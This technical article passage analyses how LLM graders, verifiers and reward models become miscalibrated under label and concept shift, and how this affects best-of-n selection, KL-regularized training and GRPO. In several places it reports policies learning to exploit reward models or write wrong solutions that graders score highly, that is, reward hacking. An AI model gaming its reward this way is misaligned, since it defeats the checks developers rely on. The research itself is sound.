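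Developers also have to measure the constant again whenever the model, the rubric or the type of essay changes. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered grades by 133 points on the same essays, and moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. A developer can detect such a change without new human scores by running the old and new versions on the same essays and comparing their grades. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, required about 100 essays.

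## What if correct and incorrect responses themselves change?

Corrections based on label shift can fail badly when incorrect responses become more convincing or correct ones become harder to recognize. Verifiers miss more of a strong policy's mistakes than a weak policy's, and they reject more correct solutions when problems are hard. A developer often can't detect such a change from unlabeled scores, and so needs labeled responses from the new policy on the new problems.

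### Stronger policies make less visible mistakes

Zhou and colleagues tested every pairing of 15 language models as policy and verifier. TPR was mostly above 0.7 and approached 1 as the policy got stronger. But the verifiers also passed far more of the incorrect solutions from strong policies. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's incorrect solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's, so its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

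The base rate can't affect the false positive rate (FPR), and a different mix of problems can't explain the rise, because the researchers compared the policies on the same problems. They kept only problems on which every policy had made at least one mistake, then drew one incorrect solution per policy for each problem and averaged over eight draws.

This is likely because weak policies make obvious errors. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 incorrect solutions for contradictions, basic math mistakes and missing final answers, and these flaws became less common as policies got stronger. In their case studies, a strong policy would miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. Two verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict also missed more errors from stronger policies.

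This sharply lowers J. On Qwen3-32B's solutions, Qwen2.5-72B's J is at most 0.17, even if its TPR is 1. On Llama's solutions, its J was 0.58 if its TPR was 0.9, or 0.38 if its TPR was only 0.7. Even in the second case, J fell by more than half.

Suppose a team measures the verifier on Llama's solutions, finds a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.32, and uses these rates to correct Qwen3-32B's pass rate. Suppose also that the verifier's true TPR on Qwen3-32B is 0.98. If Qwen3-32B solves half the problems, the verifier passes 90.5% of its solutions, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 101%. If it solves none of them, the estimate is still 88%. (Differing error rates also caused the reversal in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen.)

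Correcting for the base rate alone can make a grader more overconfident. A stronger policy has a higher base rate, so the odds formula raises the probability that a passed solution is correct. With Llama's error rates and a base rate of 70%, that probability is 87%. With the FPR of 0.83, it is 73%, only 3 points above the base rate.

### Harder problems and different kinds of answer

Problem difficulty mainly affects TPR. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers recognized correct solutions less often on harder problems, while their rate of catching incorrect ones showed no clear trend. Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which fails when they can't solve it. In 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections in the hard group, its own solution contained a mistake.

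J can become negative on multiple-choice questions. Suppose there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct response and passes an incorrect response half the time, when the response happens to match the verifier's wrong option. Its J is −0.5, so its pass rate falls as the policy improves. The researchers found below-random balanced accuracy on hard questions in natural-language reasoning, where some questions had only three options.

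A grader's error rates can also depend on how a policy answers. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) had GPT, Grok and Gemini judge answers that the same three models wrote from source material containing a false claim. A "positive" is an answer that repeats the false claim. Each judge's TPR varied by 5 to 8 percentage points depending on which model wrote the answer. Precision varied by 10 to 16 points, though part of that could come from differences in how often the models repeated the claim.

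Judges raised false alarms on 209 answers that had avoided the false claim, and 176 of those answers either pointed out a conflict in the information or declined to answer. A judge's FPR on a new model will therefore depend on how often the model responds in those ways, even if its share of good answers stays the same.

### Process reward models and unfinished solutions

Process reward models raise another problem because they score partial solutions, and a partial solution's chance of success depends on which policy finishes it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to make the training labels. A policy continues a partial solution N times, and the label is the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer, K/N. The scores therefore reflect that policy's ability to finish the solution.

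Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested how well such scores predict success for six policies. For each question, they sampled eight solutions and had the policy continue each partial solution eight times. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on MATH500 and on 60 harder problems from the AIME competition, before and after they recalibrated the grader. The pass rates are for a single attempt.

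| Policy | MATH500 pass rate | ECE before | ECE after | AIME pass rate | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.07 |
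| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Most of the original error was overestimation. On MATH500, the error was largest for the weakest policies, as expected if the grader assumed too high a base rate. But on AIME, it was largest for the policy with the highest pass rate, so that assumption can't be the whole explanation.

The AIME figures give a rough lower bound on how much comes from changed responses. Adding the ECE to the pass rate gives an average score of about 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B, a difference of 41 points. Under label shift, the average score can't rise by more than the base rate does, and the base rate differs by only 14 points. So at least 27 of the 41 points must come from differences between the partial solutions themselves. R1-Qwen's failed attempts probably just look much better than Llama's. (The calculation is approximate, because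 the pass rates are for whole solutions and the ECE is for partial ones.)

For MATH500, by contrast, the same calculation gives a result compatible with label shift. From Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score rises by about 39 points and the pass rate by 57. This doesn't prove label shift, since other changes could produce the same averages.

Some of the error comes from neither the base rate nor the text. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a score's error into two parts:

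score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the probability that the policy used for the training labels would finish a given partial solution correctly, and q₂ is the same probability for the current policy. The second part can be large even if the grader predicts q₁ perfectly. It is a form of concept shift, because the same partial solution now has a different chance of success.

Qiao and colleagues tested this by having a weaker model, InternVL2.5-2B, finish partial solutions to geometry problems from the dataset that supplied the grader's training data. The grader overestimated the weaker model's chance of success. The overestimate was larger on a new benchmark, where the weaker model also wrote the partial solutions, so several kinds of shift probably contributed.

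### Why one adjustment isn't enough

Park and colleagues first tried temperature scaling and two other standard methods that convert each score to a new one. These often helped with weak policies on MATH500, where the grader was overconfident almost everywhere. They generally worked poorly on AIME because, as the table shows, an adjustment that removes an average error of 0.11 for R1-Qwen on MATH problems is far too small for the 0.51 error on AIME.

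The paper's own method fine-tunes the grader on 500 MATH training questions to predict a policy's success rates. The grader can use the problem and the partial solution as well as the original score, so it can lower its estimate more for a problem that looks hard. Fine-tuning reduced ECE for every policy on both benchmarks, including AIME, which wasn't in the calibration data.

The AIME results after recalibration are a bit less impressive than they look, because when nearly every attempt fails, a grader can get a low ECE by giving nearly everything a low score. Another error measure in the paper weights each range of scores equally, however few partial solutions fall in it. For Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, that error fell only from 0.46 to 0.40, so the few remaining high scores were still unreliable.

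Recalibration mattered when the scores determined how many solutions to sample. With the original scores, the system drew about one sample per MATH500 question, and Llama-3.2-1B got 23% right. With recalibrated scores, the system used 64% of a 64-sample budget, and the model got 46% right, close to the 48% it got with the full budget.

### Moving a cut-off to another task

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested what happens when a developer chooses a cut-off on one task and uses it on another. The study used about 37,000 graded solutions and seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its verifiers were simple classifiers based on signals such as the model's confidence in its words or a "probe" of its internal activations.

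Balaji chose each cut-off with a statistical rule meant to keep the share of errors among accepted solutions below a target. The rule uses labeled solutions to calculate an upper limit on that share at each cut-off, and accepts nothing if the limit is too high at every cut-off. When new solutions come from the same population as the labeled ones, the share of errors exceeds the target at most 10% of the time.

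That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that issues a cut-off in only 10% of cases can satisfy it even if every cut-off is wrong. In one simulation without any shift, 69% of the issued cut-offs missed the target, although these misses made up at most 0.3% of all cases. The misses were usually small, with typical error rates 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms.

Having few labels also makes it hard to certify any cut-off. Certifying an error rate of 10% required at least 51 accepted solutions with no errors, but the calibration sets contained only 67 to 158 problems. Balaji's improved rule starts its search at a cut-off loose enough to be certifiable. It raised the average share of accepted solutions from 5% to 16% when the target error rate was three quarters of each model's usual rate.

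For the transfer test, Balaji set cut-offs with the original rule on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and applied them to science, commonsense and logic questions. The target was each model's overall error rate on GSM8K. Of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and signal, 45 involved a task that was harder for the model than GSM8K, and the error among accepted solutions exceeded the target in 40 of them. It never did in the 27 where the task was easier. The median error among accepted solutions was 0.94 times the error among all solutions, so the verifiers barely filtered out mistakes.

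A higher error rate among accepted solutions on a harder task is partly a base-rate effect. We can estimate the size of this effect for Qwen3.5-4B with the probe. On GSM8K, 16% of all solutions were wrong, compared with about 9% of accepted solutions, so acceptance roughly halved the odds of an error. Under label shift, acceptance would roughly halve the odds on every other task too. The table compares that prediction with the results.

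| Benchmark | Errors among all solutions | Errors among accepted, predicted by label shift | Errors among accepted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard logic | 19% | 10% | 17% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 11% | 15% |
| StrategyQA | 33% | 20% | 29% |

On StrategyQA, the change in base rate alone would have pushed the error above the 16% target. On the logic tasks, it would have left the error at 10%, so the failure there came from the probe being worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. When the same model used its confidence as the signal, the observed error was higher than label shift predicts on two benchmarks and lower on the other two.

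### Selecting on the score changes the responses

Best-of-n breaks the label shift assumption even if the policy and the problems stay the same, because it selects incorrect responses that the grader scores highly. Suppose someone draws four random responses from the first section's table of 100 and keeps the one that verifier B scores highest. With a cut-off of 0.5, B passes 17.5% of incorrect responses in general but 59% of the incorrect responses kept this way. Its TPR rises from 0.80 to 0.95, and its J falls from 0.625 to 0.36.

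A team that used the original error rates to correct the winners' pass rate would greatly overestimate how many winners are correct. B passes 76% of the winners, which gives a Rogan–Gladen estimate of 94% correct, but only 46% are.

Verifier A's scores would still be calibrated for these winners. With a single problem, best-of-n selects on the score alone, so it acts like covariate shift in the scores. Averaging A's scores over the winners therefore gives the right base rate.

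This no longer works when problems of different difficulty share a cut-off. Suppose a grader passes 50% of correct responses and 5% of incorrect ones on every problem. Half the problems are easy, with a base rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a base rate of 5%. If the policy answers each problem once, 10% of the passed responses are wrong. If it answers each problem 32 times and one passed response per problem is kept at random, 32% of the kept responses are wrong. The share rises because, with 32 attempts, the grader passes at least one response to 91% of the hard problems, and about two thirds of the responses it passes on those problems are wrong.

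Balaji measured the effect on new GSM8K problems with two models. The study set the cut-offs using ordinary solutions, then applied them to the highest-scoring of up to 32 solutions. The table gives the error among accepted solutions as a multiple of the target.

| Model and signal | One solution | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
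| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Three of the four passed the target. These multiples come only from the 3% to 14% of the 1,000 random splits in which the rule produced a cut-off. The splits also reused the same 149 or 243 problems, so the exact values are uncertain.

Hard problems getting more chances to pass can't explain everything. For Qwen3-4B with the probe, the accuracy of the top-scoring solution also fell, by about 3 points between the best of 2 and the best of 32. That accuracy counts one solution for every problem, whether or not it passes the cut-off. If the decline is real, the probe must give its very highest scores to wrong solutions on some problems. (A policy in training can go further and learn to write such solutions.)

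Choosing the cut-off on solutions that have gone through the same best-of-n selection restores the guarantee, but the rule then usually accepts very few solutions. At best of 32, the average share accepted fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four cases. It rose from 9% to 22% in the fourth, Qwen3.5-4B with the probe, where selection had reduced the model's error rate to 12%, below the 16% target.

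### Checking the assumption

The most direct check is to label some responses from each policy and compare TPR and FPR. A large change takes few labels to detect. By the usual sample-size formula, about a dozen incorrect solutions per policy would be enough to detect a change in FPR from 0.32 to 0.83 most of the time. Detecting a change from 0.30 to 0.40 would take about 350 per policy.

Grouping the problems by difficulty also helps, because a stable average TPR can hide a low TPR on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues estimated difficulty without labels by sampling eight solutions per problem from a small model and dividing the entropy of the final answers by its maximum, log 8. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they all differ. With this estimate, verifiers' TPR still fell on harder problems.

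Unlabeled scores provide a weaker check. Under label shift, as Lecestre (2025), in *Robust Label Shift Quantification*, sets out, the deployed distribution is a mixture of the training distributions for each class. For a grader's scores this means

deployed scores = π × (scores of correct responses) + (1 − π) × (scores of incorrect responses)

where π is the deployed base rate. *Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) turns this into a test. If no value of π between 0 and 1 fits the deployed scores, label shift doesn't hold. The test by Lipton and colleagues can't do this, because it assumes label shift and only asks whether the base rate has changed.

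The mixture test can miss serious problems. With a pass/fail grader, any pass rate between the FPR and the TPR fits some base rate. Suppose Qwen3-32B solved only 10% of the problems in the earlier example. The verifier would pass 84.5% of its solutions, which is between Llama's FPR of 32% and TPR of 90%, so the test would find nothing wrong even though the estimated accuracy would be 91% instead of 10%.

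More detailed scores help, but they can't rule out this kind of failure. Suppose 20% of a policy's responses are correct, and 40% of its incorrect responses now get the same distribution of scores as correct ones. The deployed scores still fit the formula perfectly, with a base rate of 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 52%. No test that uses only the scores can distinguish this policy from one that is right 52% of the time. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) makes the more general point that assumptions about how two populations are related can't be verified without labels from the new one.

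Labels can also arrive gradually, for example when people review a few responses each day. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes how a team can propose a correction in advance, perhaps from domain knowledge, and check it against labeled outcomes as they come in. The paper still recommends methods such as black-box shift estimation for measuring the size of a shift when there is enough unlabeled data.

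### How much change can a correction tolerate?

Label shift never holds exactly, so some researchers study a relaxed version in which each class may change a little. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) gives the definition from *RLSbench*, which requires

max over y of D(p_train(x|y), p_test(x|y)) ≤ ε

where D is a distance between distributions and ε is the largest change allowed. Real changes may be too large for this. The 2025 paper looked at CIFAR-10 and a later test set built to resemble it, judged by eye that the difference might not be small, and simulated milder changes by altering test images instead.

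*RLSbench* found that adjusting for label shift consistently improved results even when the classes themselves also changed, so an approximate correction can be worth making. But the accuracy of the estimated class shares depended on how the classes had changed, and the paper left the mathematics of this dependence as an open problem.

For a pass/fail grader, a simple bound follows from Fiedler's bias formula. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that between calibration and deployment, the distributions of correct and incorrect responses each shift by a total variation distance of at most ε. TPR and FPR can then each change by at most ε, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate is off by at most ε/J, apart from sampling error. With ε = 0.05, that limit is about 8 percentage points for a judge with a J of 0.6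 and 25 points for one with a J of 0.2. The distance between Llama-3.1-8B's incorrect responses and Qwen3-32B's was at least 0.51.

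## What do best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning do with a miscalibrated score?

Best-of-n selection picks the same response even if the grader assumes the wrong base rate, because it uses only the ranking of the responses to one prompt. Reinforcement learning also uses the differences between scores. A wrong base rate doesn't change which policy is optimal if the reward is a log-odds, but it changes how much the policy gains from each improvement if the reward is a probability.

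### Best-of-n needs only a ranking

Doubling the log-odds or passing them through a sigmoid doesn't change which response best-of-n picks either, because the order stays the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, so the spacing of its scores doesn't matter.

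The spacing matters once the score is also used to decide when to stop sampling. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scores two candidate solutions and generates more only if the verifier rates both as incorrect. Suppose a simpler system samples one response at a time from the first section's table of 100 and stops at the first score above 0.5. With verifier A, it would draw ten responses on average and end with a correct one 80% of the time. Verifier B ranks the responses identically, but the system would stop after 3.3 draws on average and end with a correct response 53% of the time.

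### An offset in KL-regularized training

Many reinforcement learning methods maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The optimal policy has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

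Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward, and Z(x) the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the optimal policy doesn't change. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses this invariance to assume positive rewards without loss of generality. The constant can differ between prompts, so the unknown constant in a Bradley–Terry score doesn't affect the optimal policy.

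A wrong base rate adds a constant to the log-odds. If the reward is the grader's log-odds, the error therefore cancels.

By contrast, multiplying every reward by 5 has the same effect as dividing β by 5. Requiring five annotators to agree on each training pair multiplies Bradley–Terry score differences by five, as shown earlier. A developer who then keeps the usual β will train a policy that moves much further from the reference than intended.

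### Probabilities as rewards

Suppose a grader trained at a 50% base rate gives three responses to a problem log-odds of 0, 2 and 4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The policy is right on 10% of its attempts at this problem. If label shift holds, the true probabilities that the responses are correct are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.86.

The table shows how much reward the policy gains by moving from one response to the next.

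| Reward | 0 to 2, uncorrected | 2 to 4, uncorrected | 0 to 2, corrected | 2 to 4, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Probability | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Log of the probability | 0.57 | 0.11 | 1.51 | 0.64 |

When the uncorrected probability is the reward, moving from the lowest-scoring response to the middle one provides four fifths of the available gain in reward, even though the middle response is still more likely to be wrong than right. Moving from the middle response to the highest-scoring one raises the chance of a correct answer by 41 percentage points but raises the reward by only 0.10.

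This happens because a small increase in log-odds raises a probability s by s(1 − s) times that increase, and s(1 − s) is largest at s = 0.5. The uncorrected grader gives a score of 0.5 to responses with a 10% chance of being correct, so it rewards improvements to those responses most. It gives 0.9 to responses with a 50% chance, where s(1 − s) is 0.09 instead of the 0.25 it would be with a calibrated score.

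On an easy problem with a 90% base rate, the uncorrected grader instead rewards the step from the second response to the third too much. The three responses would truly be correct with probabilities 0.90, 0.985 and 0.998, so that step raises the probability by about 0.01. The grader raises the reward by 0.10 for the step on both problems, although the step adds about 30 times as many correct answers on the hard problem.

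We can also calculate the resulting policies if we treat the table of 100 responses as the reference policy's output on one problem and assume that training changes how often each row's responses appear but not the share of them that are correct. The reference policy starts at 20% accuracy. Verifier A correctly assumes this base rate, while verifier B assumes 50%.

| Reward | β | Accuracy after training with A | Accuracy after training with B |
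|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 65% | 65% |
| Probability | 0.1 | 78% | 72% |
| Log of the probability | 1 | 50% | 39% |

(The rows use different rewards and different β, so only the comparison within a row is meaningful.)

For a single problem, adjusting β easily repairs most of the damage. With B's probabilities as the reward, lowering β to about 0.057 gives 78% accuracy at the same KL divergence as A. But developers usually set one β for all problems, and problems with different base rates would need different adjustments.

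### Which reward is the right one?

Maximizing accuracy would suggest using the corrected probability, because its average is the share of correct responses. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a different goal. They want the policy to produce the responses that the reference policy would give if one kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of such a response is proportional to

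π_ref(y|x) · p(good | x, y)

Comparing this with the formula for the optimal policy shows that, at β = 1, the reward must be log p(good | x, y). *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that a calibrated reward makes KL-regularized training a principled Bayesian update. By this derivation, that is true if the reward is the logarithm of the calibrated probability, but using the probability itself gives a different policy.

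A Bradley–Terry score r has no natural zero, so Wang and colleagues define a good response as one that beats a reference response. The reward becomes log σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the sigmoid and r_ref is the reference response's score. It is nearly linear for responses well below the reference and flattens out above it. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only about 1.01.

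Their experiments also test a wrong r_ref, which is close to testing a wrong prior. They trained a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness, setting r_ref for each prompt at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. The transformed reward gave better win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence tested. Subtracting r_ref without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the invariance result predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref did worse than the raw reward. If r_ref is too low, the reward flattens while the responses are still poor, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect.

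*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found something similar with an ordinary sigmoid. Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. Their reward was σ(r − r_ref), with r_ref taken from the starting model's responses to the same prompt. An uncentered sigmoid, σ(r), did substantially worse than this centered one, even when the centered one used only one reference response per prompt.

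They also tried a sigmoid shifted to the right by 3 and made three times as steep. Near a centered score of zero, where training begins, its slope is about 1/700 of the ordinary sigmoid's. The policy improved slowly at first and later learned to exploit the reward model. The slow start is expected with such a small slope, but because the steepness also changed, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the shift.

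Only part of a sigmoid's benefit comes from its shape. After one epoch of training, Fu and colleagues compared policies with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusting for response length. The policy trained with the centered sigmoid won 70.8% of comparisons, the one trained with the raw reward won 0.1%, and the one trained with rewards rescaled by their running minimum and maximum won 67.0%. At any given moment, this rescaling only shifts and scales the rewards. The KL coefficient was only 0.005, and shrinking the reward made the KL penalty relatively stronger, which may explain much of the improvement. In a separate test with the raw reward, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate.

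Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid won only 47.6% of the comparisons in the same test. Fu and colleagues used one KL coefficient in that test, whereas Wang and colleagues tried many, so the two papers don't necessarily conflict.

Flattening high rewards also limits how far a policy can exploit errors in the grader. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2022 that optimizing too hard against a learned reward can lower the true quality of responses. This can happen even if the grader is perfectly calibrated at the start, so correcting the base rate doesn't prevent it.

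### What GRPO removes

GRPO turns each reward in a prompt's group of responses into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. When the rewards are log-odds, a wrong base rate shifts them all by the same amount and uniform overconfidence multiplies them all by the same factor, so neither error changes the advantages.

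If the reward is a probability, the subtraction and division remove a shift and a stretch of the probabilities, but not the curvature that the sigmoid adds. For a group containing the three responses from the example, the advantages would be:

| Log-odds from the grader | Uncorrected probability | Corrected probability | Log-odds as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | −1.19 | −1.22 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
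| 4 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 1.22 |

The middle response has a 45% chance of being correct, slightly below the group's average of 47%. Correcting the base rate turns its advantage from clearly positive to slightly negative.

Groups of two are an exception. Vojnovic and Yun show that the higher-scoring response always gets an advantage of 1 and the lower-scoring one −1, so only the ranking matters, as in best-of-n.

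Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how strongly GRPO regularizes each prompt. In large groups, it is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, so prompts with similar rewards get a weaker penalty. (Vojnovic and Yun also find that GRPO's penalty behaves like the KL divergence in the reverse direction, so the exponential formula above doesn't describe its optimal policy exactly. The invariance to shifts and rescaling doesn't depend on that formula.)

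Some variants drop the division by the standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, while DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal. Without the division, a wrong base rate affects how much each problem counts. With corrected probabilities, the standard deviation across the three responses is 0.31 on the hard problem and 0.04 on the easy one, so the hard problem has about seven times as much influence. With uncorrected probabilities, it is 0.21 on both.

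Developers sometimes change the weights of problems deliberately. Matrenok and colleagues study training that aims for at least one success in k attempts. They prove that it has the same optimal policy as ordinary training with the reward for a correct response multiplied by k(1 − p*)^(k−1), where p* is the optimal policy's success rate on that problem. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 at a success rate of 10% and 0.004 at 90%. GRPO's division would cancel this multiplier because every response to a problem has the same one. Changing β for each problem, instead of multiplying the reward, avoids this.

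For continuous rewards, they derive a curved transformation instead of the multiplier, and the division doesn't undo it. They also consider a reward based on rank, the share of reference responses that a response outscores. This reward is unaffected by any distortion that preserves the grader's ranking, but it discards the grader's information about how much responses differ in quality.

### Scores that barely differ

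An experiment by Razin and colleagues shows how much the spacing of scores can matter even when the ranking is perfect. They used one reward model as the ground truth and made a copy that ranked responses identically but separated them less. They also trained five ordinary reward models that ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. They put the rewards on a common scale and used each one to train Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, which subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

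The policy's true reward rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate copy than with the less accurate models. The copy's rewards had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses. Averaging the variance with an overall accuracy measure gave a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, but the same paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore at least doubles this lower bound.

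GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's scores fixes the problem of small gradients but can amplify noise. If a grader gives eight equally good responses scores between 0.981 and 0.984, the division turns these meaningless differences into advantages of ordinary size. Pass/fail rewards avoid this because identical rewards produce no update, but the model then learns nothing from those responses. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training, as accuracy leveled off.

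According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards helps when differences between scores are mostly real and hurts when scores are noisy and close together. In the paper's experiment with a Bradley–Terry style reward, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same amplification of small score differences as an "illusory advantage" that leads to reward hacking. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in the normalized gradient, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards.

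*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports the most extreme numbers. It trains recommenders on the share of people who named each item. If one list in a group contains an item that one person out of 40 named, and the other lists contain none, that item gives its list the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. One run diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally after the researchers added a control on length, so the paper treats the amplification as a worst case. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, rather than of each group, avoids the amplification.

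A wrong base rate doesn't cause this noise. If the noise is in the log-odds, GRPO amplifies it about equally whether the scores cluster around 0.5 or 0.98. But if a developer removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores to avoid the noise, each problem's weight will again depend on the base rate.

### Where an offset still matters

Some uses of a score are exposed to a wrong base rate even if the developer uses log-odds or GRPO:

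- Applying a cut-off, whether to accept an answer, stop sampling or filter training data.
- Comparing responses to different problems.
- Adding the score to another reward or penalty, if the score is a probability or if some responses get a fixed reward instead of a score.

If the better of the two earlier responses, with log-odds of 2 and 4, is longer and gets a length penalty of 0.2, it still has the higher total reward under corrected probabilities, because its probability is 0.41 higher. Under uncorrected probabilities the difference is only 0.10, so the shorter response gets the higher total reward. GRPO can't correct this, because it standardizes the total rewards, after the penalty has been applied.

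If the reward adds log-odds to other terms, a constant offset in the log-odds is harmless as long as every response gets a score. The offset can matter if a response that runs out of tokens gets a fixed reward of 0 instead. A finished response with uncorrected log-odds of 1 would beat the unfinished one, but correcting for a 10% base rate would lower its log-odds to −1.2, and it would lose. Neither outcome is obviously right, so the developer needs to choose the fixed reward with the grader's scale in mind.

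A score's spread also determines how much it influences the total when scores are added. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines rubric items worth 0 or 1 with a reward model's unbounded scores. If the two vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, the reward model accounts for 94% of the variance in the total. *MO-GRPO* (2025) standardizes each reward separately before adding them, so rescaling one of them has no effect. *Quark Medical Alignment* instead measures each reward's scale once, on the starting policy's responses, and uses those statistics throughout training.

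Giving an added reward a small weight doesn't always limit its influence. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trains a language-model agent with a small added reward for predicting what it will observe next. When every attempt in a group fails at the task, the added reward can supply nearly all of the variation in reward, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation then cancels the weight. Varying the weight over a tenfold range produced no trend in the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting.

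Wang and colleagues propose combining scores by adding the logarithms of probabilities. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the chance that the response is both helpful and harmless. For example, one response might have a 90% chance of each, and another 45% and 99%. Adding log-odds would score them equally, but the first is 1.8 times as likely to be both helpful and harmless. In their experiments, adding log probabilities beat weighted sums of raw rewards in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning.

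Calibration matters much more with this method. Suppose the helpfulness grader's log-odds are too high by 2.2, as they would be for a grader trained at 50% and used at 10%. The first response's helpfulness score rises from 90% to 99% and the second's from 45% to 88%, so the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.02. A slightly larger error would make best-of-n choose the wrong response.

### SWE-RM's training runs

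The SWE-RM study also used its graders as rewards in reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers that improved best-of-32 results by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training a policy on verifier A's scores went smoothly. With verifier B, training was unstable and eventually collapsed. (These are not the verifiers A and B from the table of 100 responses.)

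Shum and colleagues attribute the difference to discrimination and calibration together. A's expected calibration error was about a third of B's, but its AUC was also 0.095 higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

A wrong base rate alone probably didn't cause the collapse. Training used GSPO, which standardizes rewards within each group as GRPO does, with no KL penalty. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, would therefore have had no effect. B trained on one success for every four failures, so at a deployed base rate of 50%, label shift would make its log-odds too low by 1.39. For three responses with true chances of success of 12%, 50% and 88%, this changes the advantages from −1.22, 0 and 1.22 to −1.00, −0.36 and 1.36, but their order stays the same.

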